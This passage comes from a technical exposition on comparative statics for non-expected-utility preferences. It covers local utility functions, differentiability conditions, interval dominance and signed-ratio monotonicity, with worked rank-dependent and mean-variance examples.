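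Fréchet differentiability covers such lumps of probability as well, because the approximation must hold uniformly, however G approaches F. If u(z,F) is also differentiable in z, then, as Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, shows, the marginal value of the risky asset is

U1(x,w) = E[(s − r)·u1(wr + x(s − r), F)],

where F is the distribution of final wealth. This is the expected-utility formula with u1(z,F) in place of u\*1(z).

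Rank-dependent utility falls between the second and third conditions. Let u\*(z) = z and ω(p) = 2p − p², and suppose the person has $100 for sure. Replacing this with a small chance t of $101 and $100 otherwise adds only t² to V, so the local utility function is flat just above $100. It therefore gives a change of zero for an extra ε dollars for sure, but V rises by ε. The area between the two cumulative distributions is also ε, so the remainder is as large as the distance, and V is not Fréchet differentiable. Machina traces this to kinks in how V responds to payoffs. V is still Hadamard differentiable if ω has a bounded derivative, a result Raymond and Song credit to Chew and Nishimura's *Differentiability, comparative statics, and non-expected utility preferences* (1992).

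### Local utilities of the main models

The table below includes three models not yet discussed, among them weighted utility and Kreps–Porteus utility. Weighted utility is a betweenness model in which each outcome has a weight λ(z) as well as a utility v(z). Kreps–Porteus utility, named after David Kreps and Evan Porteus, separates a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. Its function g is increasing, so V ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. But g matters when V is added to another term, such as the utility of spending today.

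The last row describes someone who must make a further decision a before learning the outcome, such as choosing a home before knowing next year's income. This person maximises expected utility, but their preferences over income lotteries violate independence because the best a depends on the lottery.

| Preferences | V(F) | u(z,F) | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | ∫ u\* dF | u\*(z) | Fréchet |
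| Quadratic | ∫ R dF + ½[∫ S dF]² | R(z) + S(z) ∫ S dF | Fréchet |
| Rank-dependent | ∫ u\* dω(F) | ∫ ω1(F(y)) du\*(y), over all y up to z | Hadamard if ω1 is bounded; not Fréchet unless ω is linear |
| Weighted | ∫ λv dF / ∫ λ dF | λ(z)[v(z) − V(F)] / ∫ λ dF | Fréchet if λ and v are smooth and λ is positive |
| Kreps–Porteus | g(∫ v dF) | g′(∫ v dF)·v(z) | Fréchet if g and v are smooth |
| Induced by a later decision | max over a of ∫ v(z,a) dF(z) | v(z,a\*(F)), where a\*(F) is the best a | Fréchet under general conditions if the best a is unique |

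The entry for weighted utility follows from the quotient rule. In the last row, a small change in the lottery also slightly changes the best a. This change in a has no first-order effect on V because a was already optimal, so the local utility function is v with a held at its best value.

Two well-known models are not smooth enough. One is Faruk Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes below a lottery's own certainty equivalent (the sure amount as good as the lottery). Suppose that these outcomes get double weight, that utility is otherwise linear, and that the person has $100 for sure. Moving a small probability t from $100 to $110 raises the certainty equivalent by about 5t, and moving it to $90 instead lowers the certainty equivalent by about 20t. If a local utility function existed, splitting t equally between $110 and $90 would lower the certainty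 equivalent by about 7.5t, the average of the two effects, but the split lowers it by only about 5t. So V is not even Gateaux differentiable at a sure $100, or at any other lottery that puts positive probability on its certainty equivalent.

The other is cautious expected utility, in which the person computes a lottery's certainty equivalent under each of several utility functions and values the lottery at the lowest. V can have a kink where the function that gives the lowest certainty equivalent changes. All the certainty equivalents are equal when the outcome is certain, so V can again have kinks at sure outcomes. This limits the method in practice, since comparisons between a safe and a risky option often start from a sure outcome.

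### The direction of a change and the place where it is made

Some expected-utility results need even less than Gateaux differentiability. Chew and colleagues require only a function u(z,F) such that any small step away from F that raises the expected value of u also raises V. Disappointment aversion satisfies this because the change in the expected value of u can have the same sign as the change in V for every step, though not necessarily the same rate.

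Suppose that F\* is a person's best lottery from some set, and that an expected-utility maximiser with utility function u(z,F\*) has a unique best choice from the same set. Suppose also that the set contains the mixtures of F\* with that choice. If the choice were a different lottery G, a small step from F\* towards G would raise the expected value of u(z,F\*) and therefore raise V, which is impossible because F\* is already best. So both people choose F\*. Any property that expected utility guarantees for the best choice therefore carries over, as long as the local utility functions meet the same conditions as u\*. For example, with a fixed premium and a fixed expected payout, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser wants insurance that fully covers the part of any loss above a deductible. So does anyone whose local utility functions are increasing and strictly concave.

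This argument covers one fixed set of lotteries. When wealth rises, the set changes, and so do the best lottery and the matching expected-utility maximiser. In u(z,F), F is the lottery being changed and z is the outcome to which the person moves a little probability. Results on dominance and risk aversion restrict how u(z,F) varies with z at each fixed F, whereas a change in wealth moves z and F together.

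Choices like Allais's are evidence about how u(z,F) depends on F. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Machina cites, 86% of subjects preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. Machina accounts for this by assuming that when F improves in the sense of first-order dominance, −u11(z,F)/u1(z,F) rises or stays the same at every z. Under this assumption, which he calls Hypothesis II, people with better lotteries are more averse to a given small risk.

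Hypothesis II also has implications outside the laboratory. If a person faces a probability p of losing X dollars, the cut in p that would make up for a slightly larger X is proportional to p under expected utility, but rises less than proportionally with p under Hypothesis II. The hypothesis is no more certain than the disputed choice pattern it is based on. If it holds, it works against the usual result that investment rises with wealth, because a richer investor has a better lottery, and this change in F makes the investor more risk averse. Investment can still rise with wealth if −u11/u1 falls fast enough in z.

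Mean–variance preferences show the two effects cancelling, with the signs reversed. Let V be the mean μ of the lottery minus b times its variance, with b positive:

V(F) = μ − b·Var(z) = ∫ (z − bz²) dF(z) + bμ².

These are quadratic preferences with R(z) = z − bz² and S(z) = √(2b)·z, so the table gives

u(z,F) = z − bz² + 2bμz.

The slope is u1 = 1 − 2b(z − μ), which is positive as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by 1/(2b) or more. Since u11 = −2b,

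−u11/u1 = 2b / [1 − 2b(z − μ)].

At a fixed F, μ is fixed and the ratio rises with z. Under expected utility, an investor with this property would put less into the risky asset after becoming richer. But final wealth wr + x(s − r) has mean wr + x(E[s] − r) and variance x²·Var(s), so

U(x,w) = wr + x(E[s] − r) − bx²·Var(s).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = (E[s] − r) / (2b·Var(s)),

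which does not depend on wealth. An extra dollar of initial wealth raises every outcome by r and raises μ by r as well. The ratio depends only on z − μ, so it stays the same for each gain or loss on the risky position.

With b = 0.005, r = 1 and the asset that pays 1.5 or 0.7, the best x is 62.5 at any level of wealth. At $100 of wealth, the best lottery has a mean of $106.25. An expected-utility maximiser who always used the local utility function from that lottery would also choose 62.5 at $100, as the argument from Chew and colleagues implies, but would choose about 33 at $150. The choice drops only because μ stays at $106.25 instead of rising to $156.25.

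The last row of the table suggests why wealth drops out. The mean–variance functional can also be written as

V(F) = max over a of ∫ [z − b(z − a)²] dF(z),

because the best a is the mean. So the investor behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who commits to a spending plan a before learning z, and who pays a cost that grows with the square of the miss. A richer investor makes a larger plan. The same gamble then misses the plan by the same amounts as before, and costs the same.

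Here, checking the ratio only along z wrongly predicts a fall in investment. Raymond and Song show with another quadratic example that the error can also go in the opposite direction.

The place matters more in some models than in others. Quiggin (1991), in *Comparative Statics for Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Theory*, extends a large class of expected-utility results to rank-dependent preferences but finds that they do not extend to smooth preferences in general. *Comparative statics tests between decision models under risk* (1999) uses such differences to tell models apart. For a particular change in the odds, every risk-averse person with rank-dependent utility raises the action, but some risk-averse people with implicit weighted utility do not. Implicit weighted utility generalises weighted utility by letting the weights also depend on V(F).

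## Conditions for an objective with a single peak

A change in wealth changes both the outcome z and the lottery F, so a condition on local utility functions has to cover both changes at once. Raymond and Song obtain such a condition from the slope of the objective, U1(x,θ). They consider problems in which the action x changes the odds of the states, and the parameter θ changes either preferences or the money paid in each state. If U has a single peak in x and its slope is single crossing in θ, the best action rises with θ. Most of their work is in writing the slope in a form to which the aggregation lemma applies.

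### The slope of the objective

Suppose first that θ changes preferences, for example by making the person more tolerant of risk, and that the state s is itself the money outcome. The action x produces the lottery H(·;x) with density h(s;x), so U(x,θ) = V(θ,H(·;x)). Raising the action from x to x + t moves the person along a path of lotteries. At the start of this path, the cumulative probability at s changes at the rate H2(s;x), so Hadamard differentiability gives

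V(θ,H(·;x + t)) − V(θ,H(·;x)) = t ∫ u(s,θ,H(·;x)) dH2(s;x) + o(t).

Let h2(s;x) be the derivative of the density h(s;x) in x. Dividing by t and letting t approach zero gives

U1(x,θ) = ∫ u(s,θ,H(·;x)) h2(s;x) ds.

The function h2 is positive at states that a slightly higher action makes more likely and negative at states it makes less likely. The function integrates to zero.

Now suppose that θ changes payoffs. State s pays φ(s,θ), and x and θ together produce a lottery F(·;x,θ) over money. The same steps lead to an integral over outcomes, and changing the variable from outcomes to states again leaves h2 as the weight. Both cases therefore fit one formula,

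U1(x,θ) = ∫ v(s,θ,x) h2(s;x) ds,

in which v is the local utility of state s at the lottery the person holds:

- If θ changes preferences, v(s,θ,x) = u(s,θ,H(·;x)).
- If θ changes payoffs, v(s,θ,x) = u(φ(s,θ),F(·;x,θ)).

In the payoff case, θ enters v through both the outcome and the lottery. Under expected utility, v is u\*(s,θ), which does not depend on x.

Gateaux differentiability, which covers only straight paths, would not be enough here. Take three outcomes, let p and q be the chances of the worst and the best, and suppose the person starts with the middle outcome for sure. Let V include the term p³q/(p⁴ + q²), with a value of zero at the start. Along any straight path, p and q are proportional to t and the term shrinks at least as fast as t², so it adds nothing to the rate of change. But along the curve p = t, q = t², the term equals t/2. This curve stays within t² of the straight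 path p = t, q = 0, and yet V changes at a different rate along it. (Near the starting point, a person with this V would sometimes dislike a higher chance of the best outcome, so the example illustrates the mathematics rather than plausible preferences.)

### The three sets of conditions

Proposition 6.1 of Raymond and Song states that U1(x,θ) is single crossing in θ under three assumptions:

1. V is Hadamard differentiable.
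2. H(s;x) is differentiable in x, and H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing in s for every x̂ > x.
3. v1(s,θ,x) is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) at every x.

The second assumption is that the outcome distributions of any two actions cross at most once. The higher action makes bad outcomes more likely below the crossing and good outcomes more likely above it.

The third assumption requires that v1, the value of a slightly better state to someone who holds the lottery that x and θ produce, is never negative. It also requires that improvements in high states gain value relative to improvements in low states as θ rises. If θ changes preferences, this means that −u11/u1 falls as θ rises, at each outcome and at each lottery the action can produce.

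If θ changes payoffs, the condition's meaning depends on how it does so. When θ is an amount added to every outcome, so that φ(s,θ) = θ + s, the ratio −u11/u1 must fall as θ raises both the outcome and the lottery. When a manager receives a share θ of a firm's profit s and chooses how risky its projects are, φ(s,θ) = θs and v1 = θu1(θs,F), so θ times −u11/u1 must fall as θ rises. Under expected utility, with positive profits, this means that relative risk aversion, −zu\*11(z)/u\*1(z), falls as z rises.

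The words "at every x" are needed because each action leads to a different lottery and hence a different local utility function. Each function must pass the test, but the assumption does not restrict how the functions differ.

The mean–variance investor passes the test in an informative way. Let θ be the value of initial wealth in the safe asset, wr, let s be the gain or loss on the risky position, and let m(x) be the mean of s. Final wealth is θ + s and has mean θ + m(x). The local utility function from the previous section then gives

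v1(s,θ,x) = 1 − 2b[s − m(x)].

Since θ has dropped out, v1 is log-supermodular whether we order wealth from low to high or from high to low, provided no gain exceeds the mean by 1/(2b) or more. The best investment therefore does not change with wealth, which agrees with the explicit solution.

Like the ratio −u11/u1, the third assumption does not depend on which V represents the preferences.

Proposition 6.2 gives two alternatives to the second and third assumptions. The table shows all three versions, which correspond to the three pairs of conditions for expected utility in Athey's *Monotone comparative statics under uncertainty* (2002). In the last row, J(s;x) is the integral of −H2(t;x) over all t up to s.

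| Version | U1(x,θ) | Condition on the odds, for every x̂ > x | Condition on local utility, at every x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | ∫ v h2 ds | h(s;x̂) − h(s;x) is single crossing in s | v is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |
| Marginal utility | ∫ v1 (−H2) ds | H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing in s | v1 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |
| Curvature | ∫ (−v11) J ds | The integral of H(t;x) − H(t;x̂) up to s is single crossing in s, and the means are equal | −v11 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) |

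The utility version applies whenever the ratio h(s;x̂)/h(s;x) rises with s, because the difference h(s;x̂) − h(s;x) then changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. Its weakness, as under expected utility, is that adding a constant to v can create or destroy log-supermodularity without changing any choice. Here the constant may even vary with x and θ, so v only needs to be log-supermodular for some choice of constants, even if it fails for others.

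In the curvature version, v11 ≤ 0 means the local utility functions are concave in the state. As θ rises, aversion to small risks must shift towards high states.

### The proof at a fixed action

To prove Proposition 6.1, fix x and integrate the formula for the slope by parts:

U1(x,θ) = ∫ v1(s,θ,x)[−H2(s;x)] ds.

There is no boundary term because the cumulative probability is 0 at the lowest state and 1 at the highest for every action. −H2(s;x) is the limit of [H(s;x) − H(s;x + t)]/t as t approaches zero. The second assumption implies that each of these ratios changes sign at most once as s rises, from negative to positive, so −H2 is nonpositive up to some state and nonnegative after it.

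With x fixed, −H2 depends only on s, and v1 depends only on s and θ. The aggregation lemma applies to these two factors and implies that the integral of their product is single crossing in θ. The utility version needs no integration by parts. The curvature version needs a second round, which produces an extra term proportional to ∫ s h2(s;x) ds, the rate at which the mean changes with x. This term is zero when all actions have the same mean.

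The argument does not involve comparing local utility functions at different actions, so the lemma for expected utility is enough, even though the preferences violate independence.

### From the slope to the best action

By Raymond and Song's Lemma 5.1, the special case of interval dominance described in the first section, U satisfies interval dominance if it is differentiable and quasiconcave in x and its slope in x is single crossing in θ. The set of best actions then rises with θ on every interval of feasible actions, by Quah and Strulovici's theorem. Interval dominance also requires a strictly better action to remain strictly better as θ rises. This holds because, if x̂ is strictly better than x at θ, the slope is positive over part of the interval between them, and single crossing keeps it positive there at any higher θ̂.

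Expected utility does not need the single peak. To see why, write the gain from a higher action as the sum of the slopes along the way:

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) = ∫ₓ^x̂ [∫ v1(s,θ,x′)(−H2(s;x′)) ds] dx′.

Under expected utility, v1 is the same function u\*1(s,θ) at every x′, so we can first add up the changes in the odds to get ∫ u\*1(s,θ)[H(s;x) − H(s;x̂)] ds, then apply the lemma once to the whole gain. Without independence, v1 changes with x′. The inner integral is single crossing in θ at each x′, but a sum of single-crossing functions need not be single crossing. A single peak avoids this problem because all the slopes between x and x̂ then have the same sign whenever interval dominance requires a comparison.

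Here are the assumptions and conclusions side by side, for the marginal-utility version.

| | Expected utility | Without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of V | Holds automatically | Hadamard differentiable |
| Odds | H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing in s | The same, and H is differentiable in x |
| Utility | u\*1 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) | v1 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) at every x |
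| Shape of U in x | No restriction | Quasiconcave |
| Property of U | Single crossing in two variables | Interval dominance |
| Where the best action rises | On every menu | On every interval |

The last row matters when only certain amounts are available. Both columns cover someone who can choose any amount between 0 and 100, but only the first covers someone who must choose either 0 or 100. The plant-capacity example in the first section shows that the weaker conclusion cannot be strengthened without further assumptions. Its profit function has a single peak and a slope that is single crossing in demand, yet a firm restricted to capacities of 8 and 16 would switch from 16 to 8 as demand rises.

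Of the added requirements, quasiconcavity is the hardest to judge from the preferences alone. Let v3 be the derivative of v in x, and h22 the second derivative of h in x. Where these derivatives exist, differentiating the slope again gives

U11(x,θ) = ∫ v h22 ds + ∫ v3 h2 ds.

The second integral measures how the person's local utility function changes as the action changes the lottery. It is zero under expected utility. Otherwise it can be positive and create a valley in U, even if the probabilities change at a constant rate and the first integral is zero. This happens for the rank-dependent person who made Allais's choices. Let x be the probability of receiving lottery B instead of lottery A. The slope of U is −0.02 at x = 0 and 0.0002 at x = 1, so U falls and then rises slightly. For an expected-utility maximiser, the slope of U would be constant.

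### Two peaks

The stopping problem from the first section shows why Lemma 5.1 requires U to have a single peak. If the project yields y(x) at time x and the discount rate is δ, the slope of the owner's objective is e^(−δx)y(x). The sign of this slope does not depend on δ, so the slope is single crossing in both δ and −δ. Without the single-peak requirement, the lemma would imply that the best stopping time does not change with the discount rate. But a more patient owner may stop later because, as Quah and Strulovici explain, a change in the discount rate can change which local peak is highest, even though it does not move any of the peaks.

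The same problem can arise with rank-dependent preferences that meet every condition of Proposition 6.1. Let a lottery pay $0 with probability x, $100 with probability x and $50 otherwise, where the person chooses x between 0 and 0.3. Let u\* be 0, 1 and 2 for the three outcomes. Then

U(x,θ) = 2 − ω(x,θ) − ω(1 − x,θ).

Raising x slightly brings a benefit of ω1(1 − x,θ) per unit from the higher chance of $100, and a loss of ω1(x,θ) per unit from the higher chance of $0. The third assumption is that, at each x, the ratio of benefit to loss does not fall as θ rises. The table gives the benefits and losses for two people, which are constant within each range of x. U starts at 1 for both.

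| Range of x | Low θ: benefit, cost | Low θ: ratio | Low θ: U at end of range | High θ: benefit, cost | High θ: ratio | High θ: U at end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.50, 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.050 | 1.60, 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.060 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.010 | 0.72, 1.20 | 0.6 | 1.012 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.80, 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.070 | 0.96, 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.048 |

At every x, the person with the higher θ is more willing to accept a little extra risk. Yet the best x falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Both people have peaks at 0.1 and 0.3, and the higher θ changes which of them is higher. (Rounding the corners of ω makes it differentiable and barely changes these values. The slopes of ω between 0.3 and 0.7 do not affect any of these lotteries, so we can choose them to make ω(1) equal 1.)

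The person with the higher θ is not always more tolerant of risk. At a lottery with a 15% chance of $0, a 10% chance of $50 and a 75% chance of $100, the ratio of benefit to cost is ω1(0.25)/ω1(0.15), which is 1.5 at the low θ and 0.5 at the high one. But no x produces this lottery, and Proposition 6.1 restricts local utility only at lotteries that the action can produce.

A condition on how the slopes compare across actions can replace the single peak. Quah and Strulovici's result for the stopping problem extends to inequalities: interval dominance holds if there is a positive function α(x), rising or constant in x, such that

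U1(x,θ̂) ≥ α(x)U1(x,θ)

for almost every x. Suppose that x̂ does at least as well at θ as every action between x and x̂. Then, from any point in between, the slopes over the rest of the way to x̂ add up to zero or more. A factor that rises with x gives more weight to these later stretches, so the total gain from x to x̂ cannot become negative.

In the rank-dependent example, the slope at the higher θ is 1.2 times the slope at the lower θ in the first two ranges, but 0.6 times in the third. No rising α satisfies the inequality, because α would have to be at least 1.2 in the second range, where the slope is negative, and at most 0.6 in the third. The higher θ halves the weight on the last gain relative to the loss before it. Proposition 6.1 cannot rule this out because its condition applies to each x separately.

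When the choice is how much to spend on prevention, the objective is likely to have more than one peak, because small efforts may achieve little. A flood wall lower than the water, for example, may be useless. Zhang, Peter and colleagues (2026) study such threshold effects in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Prevention*. They use interval dominance directly to show that greater risk aversion always raises the best level of self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the size of a loss. They need further conditions for self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss.

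## Conditions that allow several peaks

When threshold effects give the objective several peaks, the slope at each action no longer determines which action is best. Raymond and Song give a second group of conditions for comparing two actions directly, regardless of how the objective behaves between them, but they place stronger restrictions on the local utility functions.

### A straight path between two lotteries

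Take two actions x̂ > x and let Hα = (1 − α)H(·;x) + αH(·;x̂) be a mixture of their lotteries. Machina's exact formula for large changes, integrated by parts, gives

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) = ∫₀¹ [∫ v1(s,θ,α)[H(s;x) − H(s;x̂)] ds] dα.

Here v(s,θ,α) is the local utility of state s, defined as in the previous section but at the mixture instead of at a single action's lottery.

Because the path is straight, V only needs to be Gateaux differentiable. The probabilities need not change smoothly with x, so the actions can be discrete options, such as three pension funds.

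Under expected utility, v does not vary with α and the outer integral disappears. Without independence, both integrals remain, the inner one over states and the outer one over the path. The aggregation lemma can establish that each inner integral is single crossing in θ, as it did for the slope at each action, but their sum over the path may not be single crossing.

It does so for the two rank-dependent people in the previous section, who choose x in a lottery that pays $0 with probability x, $100 with probability x, and $50 otherwise. Mixing the lotteries for x = 0.1 and x = 0.3 produces the lotteries for the values in between, so the two halves of the path run from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.3.

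| Part of the path | Change in U, low θ | Change in U, high θ | Benefit per unit of cost, low θ | Benefit per unit of cost, high θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.040 | −0.048 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Whole path | 0.020 | −0.012 | 1.10 | 0.93 |

In each half, the person with the higher θ gets more benefit per unit of cost. Over the whole path, that person gets less, because two-thirds of their cost falls in the first half, where the ratio is poor. For the other person, only 40% does. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.)

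### Signed-ratio monotonicity

The difficulty also shows up in plain sequences of numbers. Both −1, −3, 1 and 2, 2, 2 are single crossing, but their sum is 1, −1, 3, which is not. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, found the exact condition that prevents this. Two single-crossing functions f and g satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity if, at any θ where g(θ) < 0 < f(θ),

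−g(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −g(θ̂)/f(θ̂) for every θ̂ > θ,

and if the same holds with f and g exchanged.

The ratio −g/f is the weight on f that offsets g. If g is −1, −3, 1 and f is always 2, the ratio is 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, and any weight on f between 0.5 and 1.5 makes the sum positive and then negative. If g is −3, −1, 1, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.5 to −0.5, and no nonnegative weights make the sum turn from positive to negative. In the table above, the weight on the second half of the path that offsets the first half rises from 0.67 at the low θ to 1.33 at the high θ, so the condition fails.

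The proof uses the same idea. If every sum with nonnegative weights is single crossing, the weight on f that makes the sum zero at θ must keep it nonnegative at θ̂, which is the inequality. Conversely, if the offsetting weight never rises, any weight large enough at θ is also large enough at θ̂.

For more than two functions, it is enough that every pair satisfies the condition. Suppose three functions equal 1, −2 and 3 at θ. Quah and Strulovici group the 1 with half of the −2, group the other half of the −2 with a third of the 3, and leave the rest of the 3 alone. Each group contains at most two functions and has a sum of at least zero at θ, so its sum is also at least zero at θ̂. Curello and colleagues point out that the printed theorem omits the requirement that each function be single crossing by itself. Every pair must be checked, because two functions can each satisfy the condition with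 a third but not with each other. For example, θ³ and e^(−θ) both satisfy it with θ² + 1, but not with each other.

The aggregation lemma is the special case in which each state s contributes the function l(s)k(s,θ) of θ. If l is negative at s and positive at a higher state ŝ, the offsetting weight is proportional to k(s,θ)/k(ŝ,θ), which falls with θ when k is log-supermodular. Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, trace the premise to Karlin's work on total positivity. A weighted sum of single-peaked functions can have several peaks, and they also give a condition under which it has only one.

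The offsetting weight can also be interpreted in terms of risk. Suppose a person can choose between getting outcome b for sure and a gamble that yields either a worse outcome a or a better outcome c. The advantage of b is a weighted sum of u(b) − u(a), which is positive, and u(b) − u(c), which is negative. The offsetting weight is [u(c) − u(b)]/[u(b) − u(a)], the utility gained by winning relative to the utility lost by losing. If this ratio falls as θ rises, people with a higher θ need better odds to accept the gamble. This reasoning underlies the link Curello and colleagues establish between signed-ratio monotonicity and comparative risk aversion.

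Quah and Strulovici apply the condition, under expected utility, to a monopolist who must choose output before knowing demand. They prove that a fall in marginal cost still raises output if absolute risk aversion decreases with profit and if, when demand is strong, the price is higher and responds proportionally less to output. The firm's objective can have several peaks, and the firm need not be risk averse.

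The weights must not be negative. For θ between 0 and 2, the functions 9 − (2 − θ)³ and 12θ + 4 are both positive, so they satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. But twice the first minus the second changes sign twice, since it is −2 at θ = 0, 1.25 at θ = 0.5 and −10 at θ = 2. Kartik and colleagues compare arbitrary lotteries, so they need a condition that also covers such differences. Along the path between two given actions, every stretch of α has a positive weight, so signed-ratio monotonicity is the relevant condition.

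### Log-supermodularity in state, parameter and path

Raymond and Song use these results to extend the aggregation lemma to two sums. Let

K(θ) = ∫∫ l(s,θ,α)k(s,θ,α) ds dα.

Their Lemma 9.2 states that K is single crossing in θ if k is log-supermodular in (s,θ,α) and l meets four requirements:

1. l is single crossing in (s,θ,α) jointly, so raising any of the three variables never undoes a zero or positive value.
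2. As functions of θ, l(s,θ,α) and l(ŝ,θ,α̂) satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity whenever (ŝ,α̂) is higher than (s,α).
3. As functions of s, l(s,θ,α) and l(s,θ,α̂) satisfy it whenever α̂ > α.
4. As functions of α, l(s,θ,α) and l(ŝ,θ,α) satisfy it whenever ŝ > s.

The lemma tests only ordered pairs. It does not compare a low state late on the path with a high state early on it.

When we compare two actions, l is H(s;x) − H(s;x̂), which depends only on s. Requirements 2 to 4 then hold automatically, and requirement 1 is the usual single-crossing test on the odds. The only difficulty is with k, which is v1.

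The result is Proposition 6.3. If V is Gateaux differentiable, U has single crossing in two variables under any of the following conditions, which must hold for every x̂ > x:

1. h(s;x̂) − h(s;x) is single crossing in s, and v is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ,α).
2. H(s;x) − H(s;x̂) is single crossing in s, and v1 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ,α).
3. The integral of H(t;x) − H(t;x̂) over t up to s is single crossing in s, the means are equal, and −v11 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ,α).

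The best action then rises on every menu, including menus with gaps, however many peaks U has.

When v1 is positive, condition 2 makes three demands on it:

- **State and parameter.** At every mixture, −v11/v1 falls as θ rises.
- **State and path.** −v11/v1 also falls as the mixture moves towards the lottery of the higher action.
- **Parameter and path.** A rise in θ raises v1 by a larger proportion at mixtures closer to the lottery of the higher action.

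Let v̄1(s,θ) be the average of v1 over the path. Together, the three conditions make v̄1 log-supermodular in (s,θ), so the original lemma applies to the whole gain. To see why, take two states ŝ > s. The ratio v̄1(ŝ,θ)/v̄1(s,θ) is a weighted average of the ratios v1(ŝ,θ,α)/v1(s,θ,α) over α, with weights proportional to v1(s,θ,α). When θ rises, the ratio at each α rises by the first condition. The weights also shift towards high α by the third condition, and the ratios are higher there by the second. Both changes raise the weighted average.

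The rank-dependent pair satisfies the first two demands but not the third. The higher θ shifts weight towards the first half of the path, where the ratio of benefit to cost is low.

The proposition also holds with −α in place of α, because the direction in which we add up the path doesn't matter. A person may therefore become more risk averse along the path to the higher action's lottery, provided that θ's proportional effect is larger at the start.

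The mean–variance investor meets these conditions. At the mixture, v1 = 1 − 2b(s − μα), where μα is the mean gain or loss on the risky position. Initial wealth drops out, so both conditions that involve the parameter hold with equality. The remaining condition holds because the larger position has the higher mean, so −v11/v1 falls along the path. As before, no gain may exceed the mean by 1/(2b) or more. Suppose this investor must put either $0 or $100 into the asset that pays 1.5 or 0.7 per dollar, with b = 0.005 and r = 1. Choosing $100 adds 10 to the mean and 8 to the penalty for variance, so it is better by 2 at every level of wealth.

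### Why probability weighting fails the test

A consequence that Raymond and Song do not draw is that condition 2 excludes nearly all rank-dependent preferences. For these preferences,

v1(s,θ,α) = ω1(Hα(s))·u\*1(s,θ).

Suppose that ω1 is continuous and positive from 0 to 1, and that neither action puts a lump of probability on the worst or best state. For α̂ > α, u\*1 cancels from the ratio

v1(s,θ,α̂)/v1(s,θ,α) = ω1(Hα̂(s))/ω1(Hα(s)).

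Log-supermodularity requires this ratio to rise with s throughout, or to fall if we use −α. But at the lowest state both cumulative probabilities are 0, and at the highest both are 1, so the ratio is 1 at both ends. A monotone function with the same value at both ends is constant, so for each s, ω1 must be constant between H(s;x) and H(s;x̂). If the two distributions differ everywhere except at one crossing, ω1 is constant everywhere, so there is no probability weighting.

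Even mild weighting fails. Let ω(p) = 1.5p − 0.5p², and take three states at which the cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 under x and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under x̂. From the bottom state to the top, the ratio at α̂ = 1 and α = 0 goes 1, 0.86, 1, 1.33, 1. (The argument doesn't cover weighting functions whose slope is zero or unbounded at the ends.)

Raymond and Song suggest that one could also derive their applications from Propositions 6.3 and 6.4 under stronger conditions on local utility. Condition 2 does not make this possible for investors with rank-dependent utility.

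The fault is in the condition, however, and not in the way these people choose. For rank-dependent utility, we can do the sum over the path exactly:

∫₀¹ ω1(Hα(s))[H(s;x) − H(s;x̂)] dα = ω(H(s;x)) − ω(H(s;x̂)).

The gain from the higher action is therefore

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) = ∫ u\*1(s,θ)[ω(H(s;x)) − ω(H(s;x̂))] ds.

Since ω is increasing, the bracket has the same sign as H(s;x) − H(s;x̂). If θ does not change ω and u\*1 is log-supermodular, the original lemma applies, so U has single crossing without any assumption about peaks. This result does not apply to the people in the table above because their θ changes ω.

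In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) use the same reweighting of the odds to extend their result on unrestricted lotteries. When everyone has the same continuous ω, the difference in value between any two lotteries changes sign at most once as θ rises if and only if the utility functions satisfy the same restriction as under expected utility.

Averaging over the path first also helps with quadratic preferences. Their local utility is linear in α, so its average is the local utility at the halfway mixture, and it is enough that v1(s,θ,½) is log-supermodular in (s,θ) for each pair of actions. Mean–variance investors who differ in b, their aversion to variance, fail condition 2 because its requirement on state and path holds only for α, while its requirement on parameter and path holds only for −α. They do satisfy the halfway condition, since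 a lower b always means a lower −v11/v1.

So in both families, applying the original lemma to v̄1 works where joint log-supermodularity does not hold. The joint condition is useful mainly when we cannot calculate the average.

### When a higher action improves every prospect

Proposition 6.4 avoids the problem of sums by assuming supermodularity, which sums preserve. It assumes that V is Gateaux differentiable, that a higher action produces a first-order dominant distribution of states, and that, for every pair of actions and every α, v(s,θ,α) is supermodular in (s,θ). Under these assumptions, U is supermodular. To prove this, note that supermodularity of v means that v(s,θ̂,α) − v(s,θ,α) rises with s, so its expected value is at least as high under the higher action's distribution. The change in expected value is therefore nonnegative at each α, and so is the sum of these changes over α.

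The proposition is useful mainly when higher actions cost something, since anyone whose utility rises with the state would otherwise take the highest one.

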